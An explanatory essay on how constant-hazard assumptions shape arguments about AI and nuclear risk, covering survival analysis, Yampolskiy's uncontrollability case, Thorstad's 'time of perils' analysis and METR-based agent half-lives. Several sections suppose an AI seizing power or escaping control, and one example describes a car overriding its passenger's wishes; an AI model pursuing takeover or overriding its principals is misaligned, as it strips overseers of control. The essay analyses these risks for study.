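# Constant-Hazard Assumptions in Arguments About AI Risk

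## Hazard rates and five questions to ask of a risk argument

To assume a constant hazard is to assume that, until a failure happens, it is equally likely in every unit of exposure, whether the unit is a year, a flight or a step in a task. Many arguments that artificial intelligence will end in catastrophe depend on this assumption, and so do many arguments that AI is safe enough. The tools for examining it come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, and from reliability theory, its engineering counterpart. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, nineteenth-century insurers used reliability theory to work out profitable premiums.

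A typical argument of this kind holds that a 1% risk each year makes catastrophe more likely than not within a lifetime. *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021) applies it to nuclear war. Martin Hellman, who wrote the quantitative half, rules out a risk of 10% a year because some sixty years of deterrence had passed without anyone using a nuclear weapon in war. He rules out 0.1% a year because present policies could then run for about a thousand years before one would expect disaster. That leaves roughly 1% a year, give or take a factor of three, and gives a child born today worse-than-even odds of escaping catastrophe. In a separate book chapter, Hellman puts the child's expected lifetime at about eighty-five years.

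The arithmetic is correct. Eighty-five factors of 0.99 multiply to 0.43, which leaves a 57% chance of war. But the result depends on four assumptions: this year's risk applies in all eighty-five years, each year is independent of the others, a single rate can replace the range, and the count ends at the first war. Hellman is open about the first assumption. He estimates the risk only for the coming year, then says it is reasonable to extend the estimate over the next several decades, given how uncertain it is anyway. He concedes that events would change it over a million years.

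### From a hazard rate to a survival curve

The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per unit of exposure that the failure happens now, given that it has not happened yet. NIST compares it to a car's speedometer reading, which may be 45 miles an hour at one instant and different the next. The survival probability, S(t), is the chance of getting through an exposure of length t without a failure. The cumulative hazard, H(t), is the hazard rate summed over the whole exposure. Rodríguez's *Survival Models* describes it as the sum of the risks faced from 0 to t.

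A short derivation ties the three together. In the next small stretch of exposure, dt, a fraction h(t)dt of the surviving cases fails, so S(t) drops by h(t)S(t)dt. Dividing by S(t) shows that the logarithm of S falls at the rate h(t). At the start S is 1 and its logarithm is 0; by exposure t the logarithm has fallen by H(t) in all. Hence

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

and the probability of failure by then is 1 − exp(−H(t)). A cumulative hazard of 0.1 gives a 9.5% chance of failure, a cumulative hazard of 1 gives 63%, and a cumulative hazard of 3 gives 95%. Nothing in the derivation requires the hazard rate to stay still.

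The formula requires rates, but people usually quote yearly probabilities. Stanford University's *Survival analysis* warns that adding up the chances of failure at separate moments does not give an H that works in the formula; you have to add −ln(1 − p) for each chance p. The correction is trivial at 1% (0.01005 instead of 0.01) but not at high risk. A 50% chance of failure within a year corresponds to a rate of 0.69 a year, and rates, unlike probabilities, can exceed 1.

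### Constant hazard, memorylessness and half-life

If the hazard rate is a constant h, the cumulative hazard is H(t) = ht, and survival follows the exponential curve S(t) = exp(−ht). At 1% a year, the chance of failure is about 10% within a decade, 63% within 100 years and 95% within 300. The average time to failure is 1/h, or 100 years at this rate. The half-life, the time at which the chance of having survived is one half, is (ln 2)/h, or about 69 years. Rodríguez says the exponential distribution is central to the field but probably too simple to be useful on its own.

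The exponential survival curve is memoryless, meaning that the chance of surviving a further period doesn't depend on how long one has already survived. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022), where T is the time of failure, the chance that T exceeds t + u, given that it exceeds t, equals the chance that T exceeds u. No other survival curve has this property. A civilisation that had survived 69 years at a risk of 1% a year would have the same even odds of surviving the next 69 as it had at the start, and the same would be true after 690 years. The risk doesn't grow with age, and a long record of survival is no reason to lower the estimate of it, because the rate was fixed from the start.

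In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the idea of a half-life, familiar from radioactive decay, to AI systems that do long tasks by themselves. Ord measured exposure as the time a human would need for the task, and an agent's half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is then about a third of its half-life, however capable the agent is.

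### The Weibull curve

Engineers who do not want to commit themselves to a constant rate often use the Weibull curve, which has one more number in it:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s is the exposure at which the chance of survival has fallen to 37%, whatever the value of k. The hazard falls with exposure if the shape k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 (the exponential curve), and rises if k is above 1. Doubling the exposure multiplies the cumulative hazard by 2 to the power k, which is 1.4 if k is 0.5, 2 if k is 1, and 2.8 if k is 1.5. IEEE's *Failure Rate* gives physical examples of both a falling and a rising rate. The rate falls early in a product's life as defective units drop out, and rises late as fatigue and corrosion set in.

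The shape, k, makes little difference to what happened in a period that has already been measured, but a large difference to what happens afterward. In a NIST example, car fuel pumps have a k of 1.5 and an s of 8,000 hours. A typical pump runs 800 hours a year, or 4,000 hours in five years. The cumulative hazard is then 0.5 to the power 1.5, or 0.35, so about 30% of the pumps fail. For comparison, two hypothetical makes of pump also lose 30% in five years, but one has a k of 1 and the other a k of 0.5.

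| Years of use | Failed, k = 0.5 | Failed, k = 1 | Failed, k = 1.5 (NIST's pump) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 7% | 3% |
| 5 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 39% | 51% | 63% |
| 20 | 51% | 76% | 94% |

A buyer with only the five-year figure could not tell which make she had bought. After twenty years she would have no difficulty.

Researchers have since fitted Weibull curves to AI agents too, and found k below 1, which means the hazard rate falls over time. Ord therefore revised the half-life finding in 2026, writing that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life". Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes the revision but disputes the interpretation behind it, because a mixture of tasks with different constant rates can produce the same falling curve.

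### A harmless average and a harmful extrapolation

The middle column of the pump table spreads the five-year hazard evenly over the years and carries that constant rate forward. At five years, this gives the same survival probability as the true hazard curve, because survival to a given point depends only on the cumulative hazard up to that point.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from August 2026, uses an average in this way. In its illustrative takeoff, eighteen months pass at full speed between an AI that fully automates coding and one that dominates top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time. Regulation based on outside risk assessments might reduce that to about 40%, an average of roughly 1% per company per month for three companies. This monthly figure only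 restates the total, since a 40% probability is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, which is 0.95% a month for each of three companies over eighteen months. The AI Futures Project also notes that the early stages may carry less risk than the later ones, so the highest permitted monthly risk would have to be above the average.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist turns the same judgments into a month-by-month path that shows how far the months might differ. The numbers come from a scenario rather than from measurements, but they illustrate the mechanism well. At full speed, the combined hazard climbs from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month. The eighteen-month total is 1.386, which corresponds to the same 75% probability as before. The average hazard is 0.077 a month, which gives exactly the same total over the eighteen months.

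An observer who lived through the first fifteen months of this path and projected the average hazard rate forward would predict a 7% chance of catastrophe in the remaining three months. The scenario's figure is 65%, because three quarters of the total hazard falls in those last three months. It is just as easy to overstate the risk. Gan's baseline includes no danger after month eighteen, so anyone who kept applying 0.077 a month for another year and a half would predict a further 75% chance of catastrophe in a period where the scenario has none.

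### The five questions

An argument that compounds a risk over time, or over steps or releases, needs an answer to each of these:

1. What counts as one unit of exposure?
2. Does the rate stay the same?
3. Are the draws independent?
4. Is the rate a known figure, or an average over possibilities?
5. Can anyone see a failure, survive it and correct it?

The answer to the question about exposure is a unit. In the simple constant-hazard picture, the answers to the other questions are that the rate is constant, the draws are independent, the rate is known, and the first failure is final. Each of these assumptions is labeled "assumed openly" if the author states it, "implied" if the calculation needs it but the author doesn't mention it, and "not assumed" if the author models something else or the conclusion holds without it. One argument can get different labels on different questions.

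The unit of a risk estimate deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, observes that some risks make sense as yearly rates while others attach to a single event, such as the creation of a technology, and so tallies 10-year, 50-year and per-event estimates separately. Risk that builds up with time spent in a situation is called state risk, and risk that comes with making a particular advance is called step risk. The choice of unit determines what would lower the total. Hellman expects about ten crises on the scale of Cuba in 1962, and a hundred lesser ones, in a thousand years. At 1% a year, the same period would bring about ten wars, or one for every eleven crises, leaving smaller incidents aside. Stating the risk per crisis shows that it would fall if crises became rarer, whereas a yearly rate makes it seem to come from the passage of time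 alone.

Comparisons across units can also mislead. The AI Futures Project compares its figure of 1% per company per month with the US aviation regulator's ceiling of one in a billion per flight-hour for catastrophic failures. The two numbers differ by a factor of ten million, but a month has about 730 hours, so the hourly rates differ by a factor of about fourteen thousand. That gap is still enormous, and the harm in question is far worse than an air crash.

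One question is whether the hazard rate stays the same. The one-sentence argument about a lifetime implies that it does, Hellman's fuller version openly assumes it, and Gan's path does not assume it. A cap on the hazard is easily mistaken for the rate itself. In Gan's scenario, the regulator caps the companies' combined hazard at 0.0492 a month. If the hazard stayed at the cap for the full thirty months the scenario allows, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%. On one path that complies with the cap, the companies do safety research for a year before resuming development, the hazard reaches the cap only at the end, and the chance is 8%.

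The chance of surviving ten years is the product of ten yearly chances, each conditional on having survived the years before, whether or not the years are independent. Using the same unconditional figure for every factor does require independence. Ord does this openly in the simplest version of the half-life model, which treats a task as a long run of equal subtasks with a constant and independent chance of failure. Independence also matters when combining risks that run in parallel. If three companies each have a 1% monthly chance of failure and their failures have separate causes, the combined rate is 3% a month, which gives 42% over eighteen months. If a single shared flaw would bring down all three together, the combined rate is 1% a month, which gives 17% over eighteen months. With safeguards, a shared flaw raises the combined risk instead of lowering it. Two safeguards that each fail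 one time in ten fail together one time in a hundred if they are independent, and one time in ten if the same fault defeats both.

Authors may most readily skip the question of whether the rate is known, because a best estimate looks so much like a known rate. The tutorial *Hazard and Survival* takes a tumour with a 2% yearly chance of turning malignant and points out that the long-run answer differs substantially if the 2% is an average over patients with different chances. If 0.3%, 1% and 3% a year from Hellman's range get equal weight, the average rate is 1.43%, and compounding that over eighty-five years gives a 70% chance of war. Compounding each rate separately and averaging the results gives 57%, which is the correct answer. Averaging first overstates the risk because the high-rate cases cannot fail more than once. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, argues more broadly that "means are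 misleading" whenever the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. That seems too strong. The problem comes from averaging the rates before compounding them, and the average probability is still the right number to use for the expected loss in a single decision about a single period.

The last question is whether a failure is final. NIST uses the terms "hazard rate" and "failure rate" only for things that fail once and are not repaired. For systems that are repaired and restarted, it uses "rate of occurrence of failures." An AI takeover would be a failure of the first kind. The AI Futures Project says so openly, and infers that risk must be assessed in advance, since evaluation after the fact is useless when a single failure is irreversible. However, a mistake by an AI agent in the middle of a task ends the attempt only if it goes unnoticed or the agent cannot undo it. Ord took the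 good fit of the constant-hazard model as a sign that the agents of 2025 were poor at recovering from earlier errors.

Nuclear war is a mixed case because nobody could correct a full-scale war, but the close calls before it are visible and survivable. Vinton Cerf's half of Hellman and Cerf recounts some, including a Soviet submarine captain in 1962 who ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo before someone talked him down, and the false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018. Each gave a government something to fix. A constant risk of 1% a year implies either that governments fix nothing or that new dangers appear exactly as fast as old ones disappear.

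## Does any lasting risk make catastrophe certain?

Governments can reduce the yearly risk of an irreversible catastrophe by learning from close calls. But a common argument holds that safety work can only postpone the catastrophe, because it must happen eventually if every year carries some chance of it, however small.

Catastrophe is eventually certain if the annual risk never drops below some fixed level above zero. With a minimum risk of 0.01% a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is at most 37%, and the chance of surviving 100,000 years is at most 0.005%. But a risk can also stay above zero every year while shrinking so quickly that a civilisation has a good chance of never suffering the catastrophe.

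### The condition for long-run survival

The chance of surviving to time t is exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the cumulative hazard. As t grows, this chance falls towards zero if H(t) grows without limit, but if H(t) levels off at a finite total C, the chance of surviving forever is exp(−C), which is more than zero.

The same test works for separate periods if we add up the chance of catastrophe in each one, given survival up to then. If none of these chances is 100%, there is a positive chance of surviving for ever exactly when the sum is finite. That chance can still be small, since a cumulative hazard of 5 leaves only a 0.7% chance of survival.

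Three hazard rates that all start at 1% a year show how much the chance of eventual catastrophe depends on how fast the hazard declines. The first stays constant, the second halves every ten years, and the third falls in proportion to 1/(1 + t/100), with t in years.

| Chance of catastrophe within | Constant | Halving every ten years | Falling as 1/(1 + t/100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.5% | 7.0% | 9.1% |
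| 100 years | 63% | 13% | 50% |
| 1,000 years | 99.995% | 13% | 91% |
| 10,000 years | practically 100% | 13% | 99% |
| All time | 100% | 13% | 100% |

The halving hazard adds up to 0.01 × 10/(ln 2), or 0.144, which gives a 13% total chance of catastrophe. Nearly all of that risk falls in the first century, although the hazard never reaches zero. The hazard in the last column also keeps falling, to 0.5% a year after 100 years and 0.1% after 900. But its cumulative total, ln(1 + t/100), grows without limit, so catastrophe is still certain but takes longer.

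That last path lies exactly on the border between hazards with a finite total over all time and those with an infinite one. If the hazard fell as 1/(1 + t/100) raised to a power p above 1, the total would be 1/(p − 1). A power of 2 gives a 37% chance of surviving for ever, while a power of 1.1 gives only 0.005%. Every Weibull curve makes eventual catastrophe certain, because its total hazard up to time t, (t/s)^k, grows without limit for any k above zero. A fitted Weibull shape below 1 therefore means that the hazard falls, but not fast enough to leave any chance of surviving for ever.

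### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

The best-known version of the inevitability argument for AI comes from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who puts the chance that superintelligent AI will wipe out humanity above 99%. He explained it in full in a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. When Fridman asked for the chance that such an AI would destroy civilisation within a hundred years, Yampolskiy answered that controlling it would take a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He said developers may do well with the next few models, but the systems keep improving, eventually modify themselves, and interact with malicious people. He added that humanity gets only one chance, unlike the victim of a hacked account, who can get a new password. He recast the question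 as whether anyone can write the most complex software ever without a single bug and keep it that way for a century or more.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break podcast interviews down into premises, and reconstructed Yampolskiy's case as one nested argument in which every premise supports the same conclusion. Not all of the premises depend on time. Some concern repetition, such as the claims that the systems keep changing and that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. Yampolskiy left the claim about bugs unstated, and Koçak and colleagues supplied it. Other premises concern what anyone can prove. Formal verification, the mathematical checking of software, can approach certainty but never reach it, and a self-modifying system can store parts of its code outside itself, where no guarantee covers them.

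Yampolskiy conflated the two when Fridman asked him about verification. He said that more resources might raise confidence to 99.9% and beyond, but that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years would still go wrong. Such a system would make about three billion billion decisions. If failures were independent, keeping the total risk to 1% would require a failure chance of about one in 300 billion billion per decision, and no amount of testing could establish that.

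However, the same system makes all the decisions, so their risks are not independent. Someone who is 99.9% confident in a proof of safety has a 0.1% doubt about whether the proof is sound, and that doubt applies once to all the decisions together. If the proof is sound, the billionth decision is as safe as the first. Repetition makes failure nearly certain only if each decision, or each change to the system, carries a separate, independent risk of 0.1%.

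Yampolskiy argues that learning systems do create new risk each time they change. The online essay *Designing for perpetual control* opens with his remark that the software is not static, so somebody would have to guarantee that each new iteration is as safe as the one before. The essay argues that only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of modifications may be safe, in which case a machine that keeps modifying itself will eventually depart from them. A friend of the essayist adds that developers would have to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities in all areas, and every more advanced system after it.

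This is a better argument than the one about decisions, since each new generation of AI really is a new draw. But it still depends on how the risk changes from one generation to the next. Suppose the first handover carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If every later handover carries the same risk, the chance of survival falls below one half by the seventh. If each generation instead halves the risk of the next handover, the chance of surviving infinitely many handovers is 81%.

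Catastrophe need not be certain even if, as Yampolskiy says, confidence in safety never reaches 100%. Suppose that confidence is 99.9% for the first system, 99.99% for the second, 99.999% for the third, and so on. The total risk from the infinite series is then about 0.11%. The dispute is over whether confidence could rise that fast. Yampolskiy thinks it could not. He argues that each step toward certainty takes exponentially more resources, that nobody can verify code that keeps rewriting itself, and that an AI verifier would itself need a verifier. These are serious engineering objections, but a longer future does not strengthen them.

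Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime AI safety researcher, correctly said that an impossibility proof would have to rule out "bounded low cumulative failure probability" over many rounds of self-modification. This is the finite cumulative hazard condition, with the further requirement that the total be small. Yampolskiy quotes him in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), in a survey of writers who think AI is uncontrollable, and observes that neither they nor their opponents have produced rigorous proofs.

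The repetition argument applies to more than AI. A commenter on *Designing for perpetual control* replies that humanity, too, is a machine that never stops learning, so by the same logic it would be doomed even without AI. The argument also applies to Yampolskiy's own remedy. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he rejected a pause in favour of a permanent ban on general superintelligence, and remarked that not doing things is very easy. But a permanent ban has to hold every year. If it has a 1% chance of lapsing each year, it has a 63% chance of lapsing within a century. A ban might still be the safest choice available, but its defenders cannot reject the alternatives merely because they have to work for ever.

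Elsewhere in the Fridman interview, Yampolskiy makes an argument that does not assume a constant hazard. He accepts that defenders can keep up with AI for a while, but expects the gap in intelligence to become too wide, because defenders must protect an infinite surface and an attacker needs only one hole. That describes a rising hazard, which would make catastrophe certain sooner. The premise is open to dispute. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer and prominent sceptic about such risks, expects countermeasures to appear as they have for earlier technologies. Koçak and colleagues trace the two men's disagreement largely to different views on how fast capabilities will arrive and whether failures will be recoverable, not on whether extinction would be acceptable.

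### What the impossibility results add

Yampolskiy's papers contain the part of his case that needs no hazard model. In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he concludes that the control problem has no solution and that AI can at best be made safer, never 100% safe. He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, reasoning that anyone who could control it could control anything simpler.

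One of Yampolskiy's arguments concerns a self-driving car. Under explicit control, the car obeys an order to stop immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under delegated control, it takes its passenger to the gym without being asked, because it has concluded that a workout would do the passenger good. Yampolskiy argues that every intermediate arrangement trades the risk of foolish or malicious human orders against the loss of human control. If the argument is right, it applies from the first day, so a constant hazard is "not assumed". The argument from repetition, by contrast, requires at least that the hazard stay above some positive minimum, which it leaves "implied".

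An impossibility result about guarantees supports a much weaker conclusion than a 99% chance of extinction. It shows that nobody can prove the hazard is zero, but the hazard could still be low. Similarly, the lack of a guarantee that a bridge will stand doesn't mean it will fall. Yampolskiy also writes that losing control to an AI would not necessarily mean an existential risk, only that humans were no longer in charge. To conclude that extinction is nearly certain, he would have to show that nobody can make a superintelligence even probably safe, which is a far stronger result, or rely again on the argument from repetition.

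His most recent account of the number uses both. In September 2026 he said on The Great Simplification that the 99% represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence, and that the individual nines do not correspond to any property of a model, so his figure should not be read as the output of a hazard calculation. But he added that once people have built an uncontrolled superintelligence, it is "a question of time" before it decides to do something with humanity. That claim does depend on the hazard, because waiting makes catastrophe certain only if the cumulative hazard over the wait is infinite.

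Yampolskiy has been less rigorous about the nines elsewhere. In the Digital Disruption episode *Roman Yampolskiy*, the host asked him about a figure of 99.99%, and he replied that another nine should be added every time he met someone with independent reasons for expecting doom. Each extra nine cuts the chance of survival tenfold, so each new reason would have to be a separate threat with a 90% chance of killing everyone. He also conceded in the interview that one of his proofs might contain a mistake. If the chance of a decisive mistake is even 1%, the total chance of extinction can reach 99.99% only if extinction would still be at least 99% likely with the proof refuted.

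### Why constant risk lowers the value of prevention

So far the constant-hazard assumption has supported alarm, but it also supports a reason to worry less about preventing extinction, which the philosopher David Thorstad sets out in *High risk, low reward*. Thorstad challenges the claim that there is astronomical value in reducing existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In the classic argument for that claim, Derek Parfit says that a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Many who accept this argument also believe that the risk is high, and it seems natural that a higher risk should make prevention more valuable.

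Thorstad starts from a model by Toby Ord, the philosopher who also proposed the half-life for AI agents, and explicitly states three assumptions: each century of human existence has the same value, v; each century carries the same risk, r; and every catastrophe is an extinction, after which there is no more value. The second assumption is a constant hazard, with the century as the unit of exposure.

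The result takes only a few lines. Let V be the expected value of the future, counting a century only if humanity survives it. With probability 1 − r, humanity gets through the present century, gains v, and then faces exactly the same prospect again. So

V = (1 − r)(v + V)

which gives V = v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century the future is worth four centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth 999. The value of getting through the present century is v + V, which works out to v/r. Removing this century's risk entirely raises the chance of getting through by r. The gain is r × v/r, or v.

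If the risk is the same in every century, the value of removing this century's risk does not depend on how large it is. Removing all of it is worth one century, whether the risk was 20% or 0.1%, and removing a fraction f of it is worth that fraction of a century. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove now, but the future this saves is proportionally shorter because the same danger returns in every later century.

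Thorstad then tries several ways to rescue the astronomical value, and most of them do little for someone who thinks the risk is high:

- If an intervention removes a fixed number of percentage points, high risk makes it worth less. One point off a 20% risk is worth a twentieth of a century, and one point off a 2% risk is worth half a century.
- If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half a century at a risk of 20%, and 50 centuries at 0.2%. With growth in proportion to the square, the figures are 4.5 and 49,950.
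- If an intervention removes a tenth of the risk in every century for ever, it is worth five ninths of a century at a risk of 20%.

Exponential growth is the exception, because at a 20% risk per century, the expected value of the future becomes infinite once the value of a century grows by 25% per century, or about 0.22% a year. Thorstad considers such growth implausible if it must continue indefinitely. He calculates that income growth of 2.1% a year would raise income per person above 10 to the power 100 dollars within 110 centuries, and adds that a person a million times richer is not a million times better off. This is a good objection to growth of 2.1% a year but is less obviously decisive against 0.22%, although even that rate could hardly continue for a million years.

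Dropping the assumption of a constant hazard changes the result most. Suppose the risk is r this century and q in each later one. Getting through this century is then worth v/q, where v is the value of one century, so removing this century's risk is worth r/q centuries. If r and q are equal, the answer is one century, as before. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each later one, the answer is 2,000 centuries. The astronomical value comes almost entirely from the fall in risk after this century.

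None of this requires humanity to survive forever. A constant risk of 0.01% per century still makes extinction certain, but the average wait is about a million years. When the hazard falls as 1/(1 + t/100), extinction is also certain, but the average wait is infinite because the rare long survivals are so long. Whether catastrophe eventually happens is therefore a poor guide to the value of preventing one now.

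### Is this a time of perils?

The time of perils hypothesis is that risk is high now but will later fall permanently to a very low level. People usually credit it to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined many planets on which intelligent creatures discover science and suddenly gain the power to destroy themselves. Some of these civilisations limit what they may do and survive, while others perish. Parfit discussed the related idea that the present is the hinge of history, an especially influential time. Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, agrees with Sagan that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom. He hopes that humanity will mature as it acquires virtues such as patience, prudence and unity.

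For the hypothesis to support an astronomical value, the perilous period must be short as well as the later risk low. Thorstad calculates what it is worth to remove a tenth of this century's risk if the risk is 20% per century for as long as the perils last. The values are in centuries:

| Length of the perilous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
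| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

He compares a person who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of one weekend with a person who faces the same risk every day for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving and good reason to spend money on safety. The second is almost certain to die and would do better to enjoy the time left.

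Thorstad finds the arguments for a short period of high risk and a steep drop unconvincing. People who think the risk is high mostly blame new technology, and since future technology will be more powerful, their own reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. The appeal to wisdom lacks detail. Unity, for example, would make a government care about all of humanity instead of only its own citizens, but several countries already contain 5% of the world's people, so unification could multiply the number of people their governments care about by at most twenty. Even if risk also fell twentyfold, from 20% to 1%, removing this century's risk would be worth 20 centuries rather than 2,000. He also doubts economic models, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner's, in which richer societies buy more safety.

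Settling other planets, which Sagan favoured, would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand, so nearly all of the one-in-six total risk he estimates comes from human activity. A colony on Mars would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence or an engineered pandemic.

Ord's figure for natural risk also shows how demanding the hypothesis is. His estimate of one in ten thousand, or 0.01%, equals all of the later risk in the 2,000-century calculation. Unless natural risk falls too, the risk from war, engineered disease and every technology not yet invented would have to drop to almost zero.

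These objections leave the time of perils hypothesis unproven but not negligible. Someone who gives it only a 1% chance, and otherwise expects 20% risk per century for ever, should still value removing this century's risk at about 21 centuries. The 1% chance of gaining 2,000 centuries contributes 20 of these, and the 99% chance of gaining one century contributes about one more. Thorstad's result therefore shows that the case for astronomical value depends on the hypothesis, but not that it requires confidence in the hypothesis.

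The most direct way out of the perils is for advanced AI to end them, which Thorstad mentions in a footnote but sets aside. AI might do this, for example, by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every existential risk, a possibility he attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An aligned superintelligence, one that reliably acts as people would want, has two advantages over wisdom and virtue. It might arrive soon, and it could plausibly work on pandemics, wars and asteroids together. Yampolskiy partly agrees. He told a climate conference that superintelligence would either solve climate change trivially or leave nobody alive to worry about it.

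But aligned AI would also have to remove the danger from AI itself, and keep it away through every later generation of systems. The commenter on *Designing for perpetual control* who applied the argument to humanity doubts that this would happen by itself, since more powerful intelligence brings both more powerful risks and more powerful means of dealing with them. The two arguments cannot both succeed on this question. If every self-modifying system carries a substantial risk that never falls, aligned AI cannot end the time of perils. Ending it would require at least one such system that keeps its risk very low for a very long time, and Yampolskiy says nobody can build one.

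## Do small errors rule out long tasks?

If a system that makes enough decisions must eventually go wrong, the same should be true of a system that is trying to do harm. An AI trying to seize power would have to complete a long series of steps. With a small, constant chance of a fatal mistake at each step, a long plan would very likely fail, and a longer one would be even more likely to. The constant-hazard assumption is reassuring in this case because it is the AI's harmful plan that fails.

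### LeCun's argument

The best-known version of the calculation is Yann LeCun's. It concerns autoregressive language models, which produce an answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and predict each token from those before it. Suppose every token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable ones. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still acceptable at the end is then

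(1 − e)^n

which falls exponentially as n grows. LeCun presented this at a New York University debate in March 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". In a later interview with Lex Fridman, which *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* quotes at length, he used it to explain why language models hallucinate, or make things up.

LeCun told Fridman that the calculation requires errors to be independent, which he called "a very strong assumption". It also requires errors to be permanent, which he did not mention. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists both conditions, as well as a constant e, and concludes that the algebra is sound but may not describe the systems people run. With an e of 1%, the half-life of an answer is about 70 tokens, or two or three sentences. Language models routinely write coherent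 text many pages long, so either e is far below 1% or most errors do no lasting damage.

### What repair does to the arithmetic

At a 1% risk of error per step, an agent has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without an error. If it catches and repairs half of its errors as they happen, the risk of an unrepaired error drops to 0.5% per step, and the chance of getting through without one rises to 61%. If it repairs 90% of them, the chance is 90%. Repairing a share c of the errors reduces the hazard rate from e to e(1 − c), so the chance of survival still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but more slowly.

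Another kind of repair changes the shape of the curve. Miranda suggests a model in which the agent is either on track or off it, and can return at any later step. Suppose it has a 1% chance of leaving the track at each step and, once off, a 10% chance of returning at each step. The chance of being on track then levels off at 0.10/(0.01 + 0.10), or about 91%, where departures and returns balance, however long the task is.

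| Chance of success after | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| Half of errors caught at once | 61% | 0.7% | practically 0% |
| 90% caught at once | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99% caught at once | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 10% chance per step of getting back on track | 91% | 91% | 91% |

In the last row, unlike in the other rows, the agent succeeds if it is on track at the end, even if it went off track earlier. This standard suits a computer program that only has to work when it is finished, but not a task where some errors can't be undone, such as a payment to the wrong account. Miranda offers the model as a hypothesis to test on systems whose work a proof checker can inspect, and does not yet have results.

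### Ord's half-life for AI agents

Applying any of this to real tasks requires measured failure rates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published some in 2025. Its team, led by Thomas Kwa, gave AI agents 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and compared their success rates with the time each task took a human. For each model, the team estimated a time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon of the best models was doubling every seven months.

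Kwa's team fitted a curve with two free parameters to each model's results. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Ord tried an exponential curve, which has only one free parameter, on the same data. It fitted some models' results better than the two-parameter curve and others worse, but did about as well overall, so Ord preferred it as the simpler explanation. He did not run a formal statistical comparison, and he called the evidence "merely suggestive".

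If the hazard is constant, the horizon at any other success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The best model in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which gives these predictions:

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 19 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 9 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 51 seconds |
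| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 5 seconds |

METR estimated the 80% horizon at 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 19 minutes, given the noise in the data. The gap was wider for GPT-5 a few months later. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A constant hazard predicts 44 minutes at 80%.

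A Weibull curve through GPT-5's two figures has a shape of 0.67, so the hazard falls with task length. On tasks four times as long as the 50% horizon, the agent has a 6% chance of success under a constant hazard and a 17% chance under the Weibull curve. But the Weibull curve also shortens the 99% horizon from two minutes to about fourteen seconds. So GPT-5 was less reliable on short tasks and more likely to complete long ones than Ord's model predicts, which weakens the argument that errors will stop long plans. Gus Hamilton's analysis of METR's data, which led Ord to revise his finding, also shows a falling hazard.

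Ord left open whether the pattern would hold for other work, because the tasks he studied could all be scored automatically, involved no other agents, and had lax resource limits. He also noticed that humans did not follow the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would give them a 6% chance of success on twelve-hour tasks, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better than AI agents at correcting earlier mistakes, or the data may combine people of different ability.

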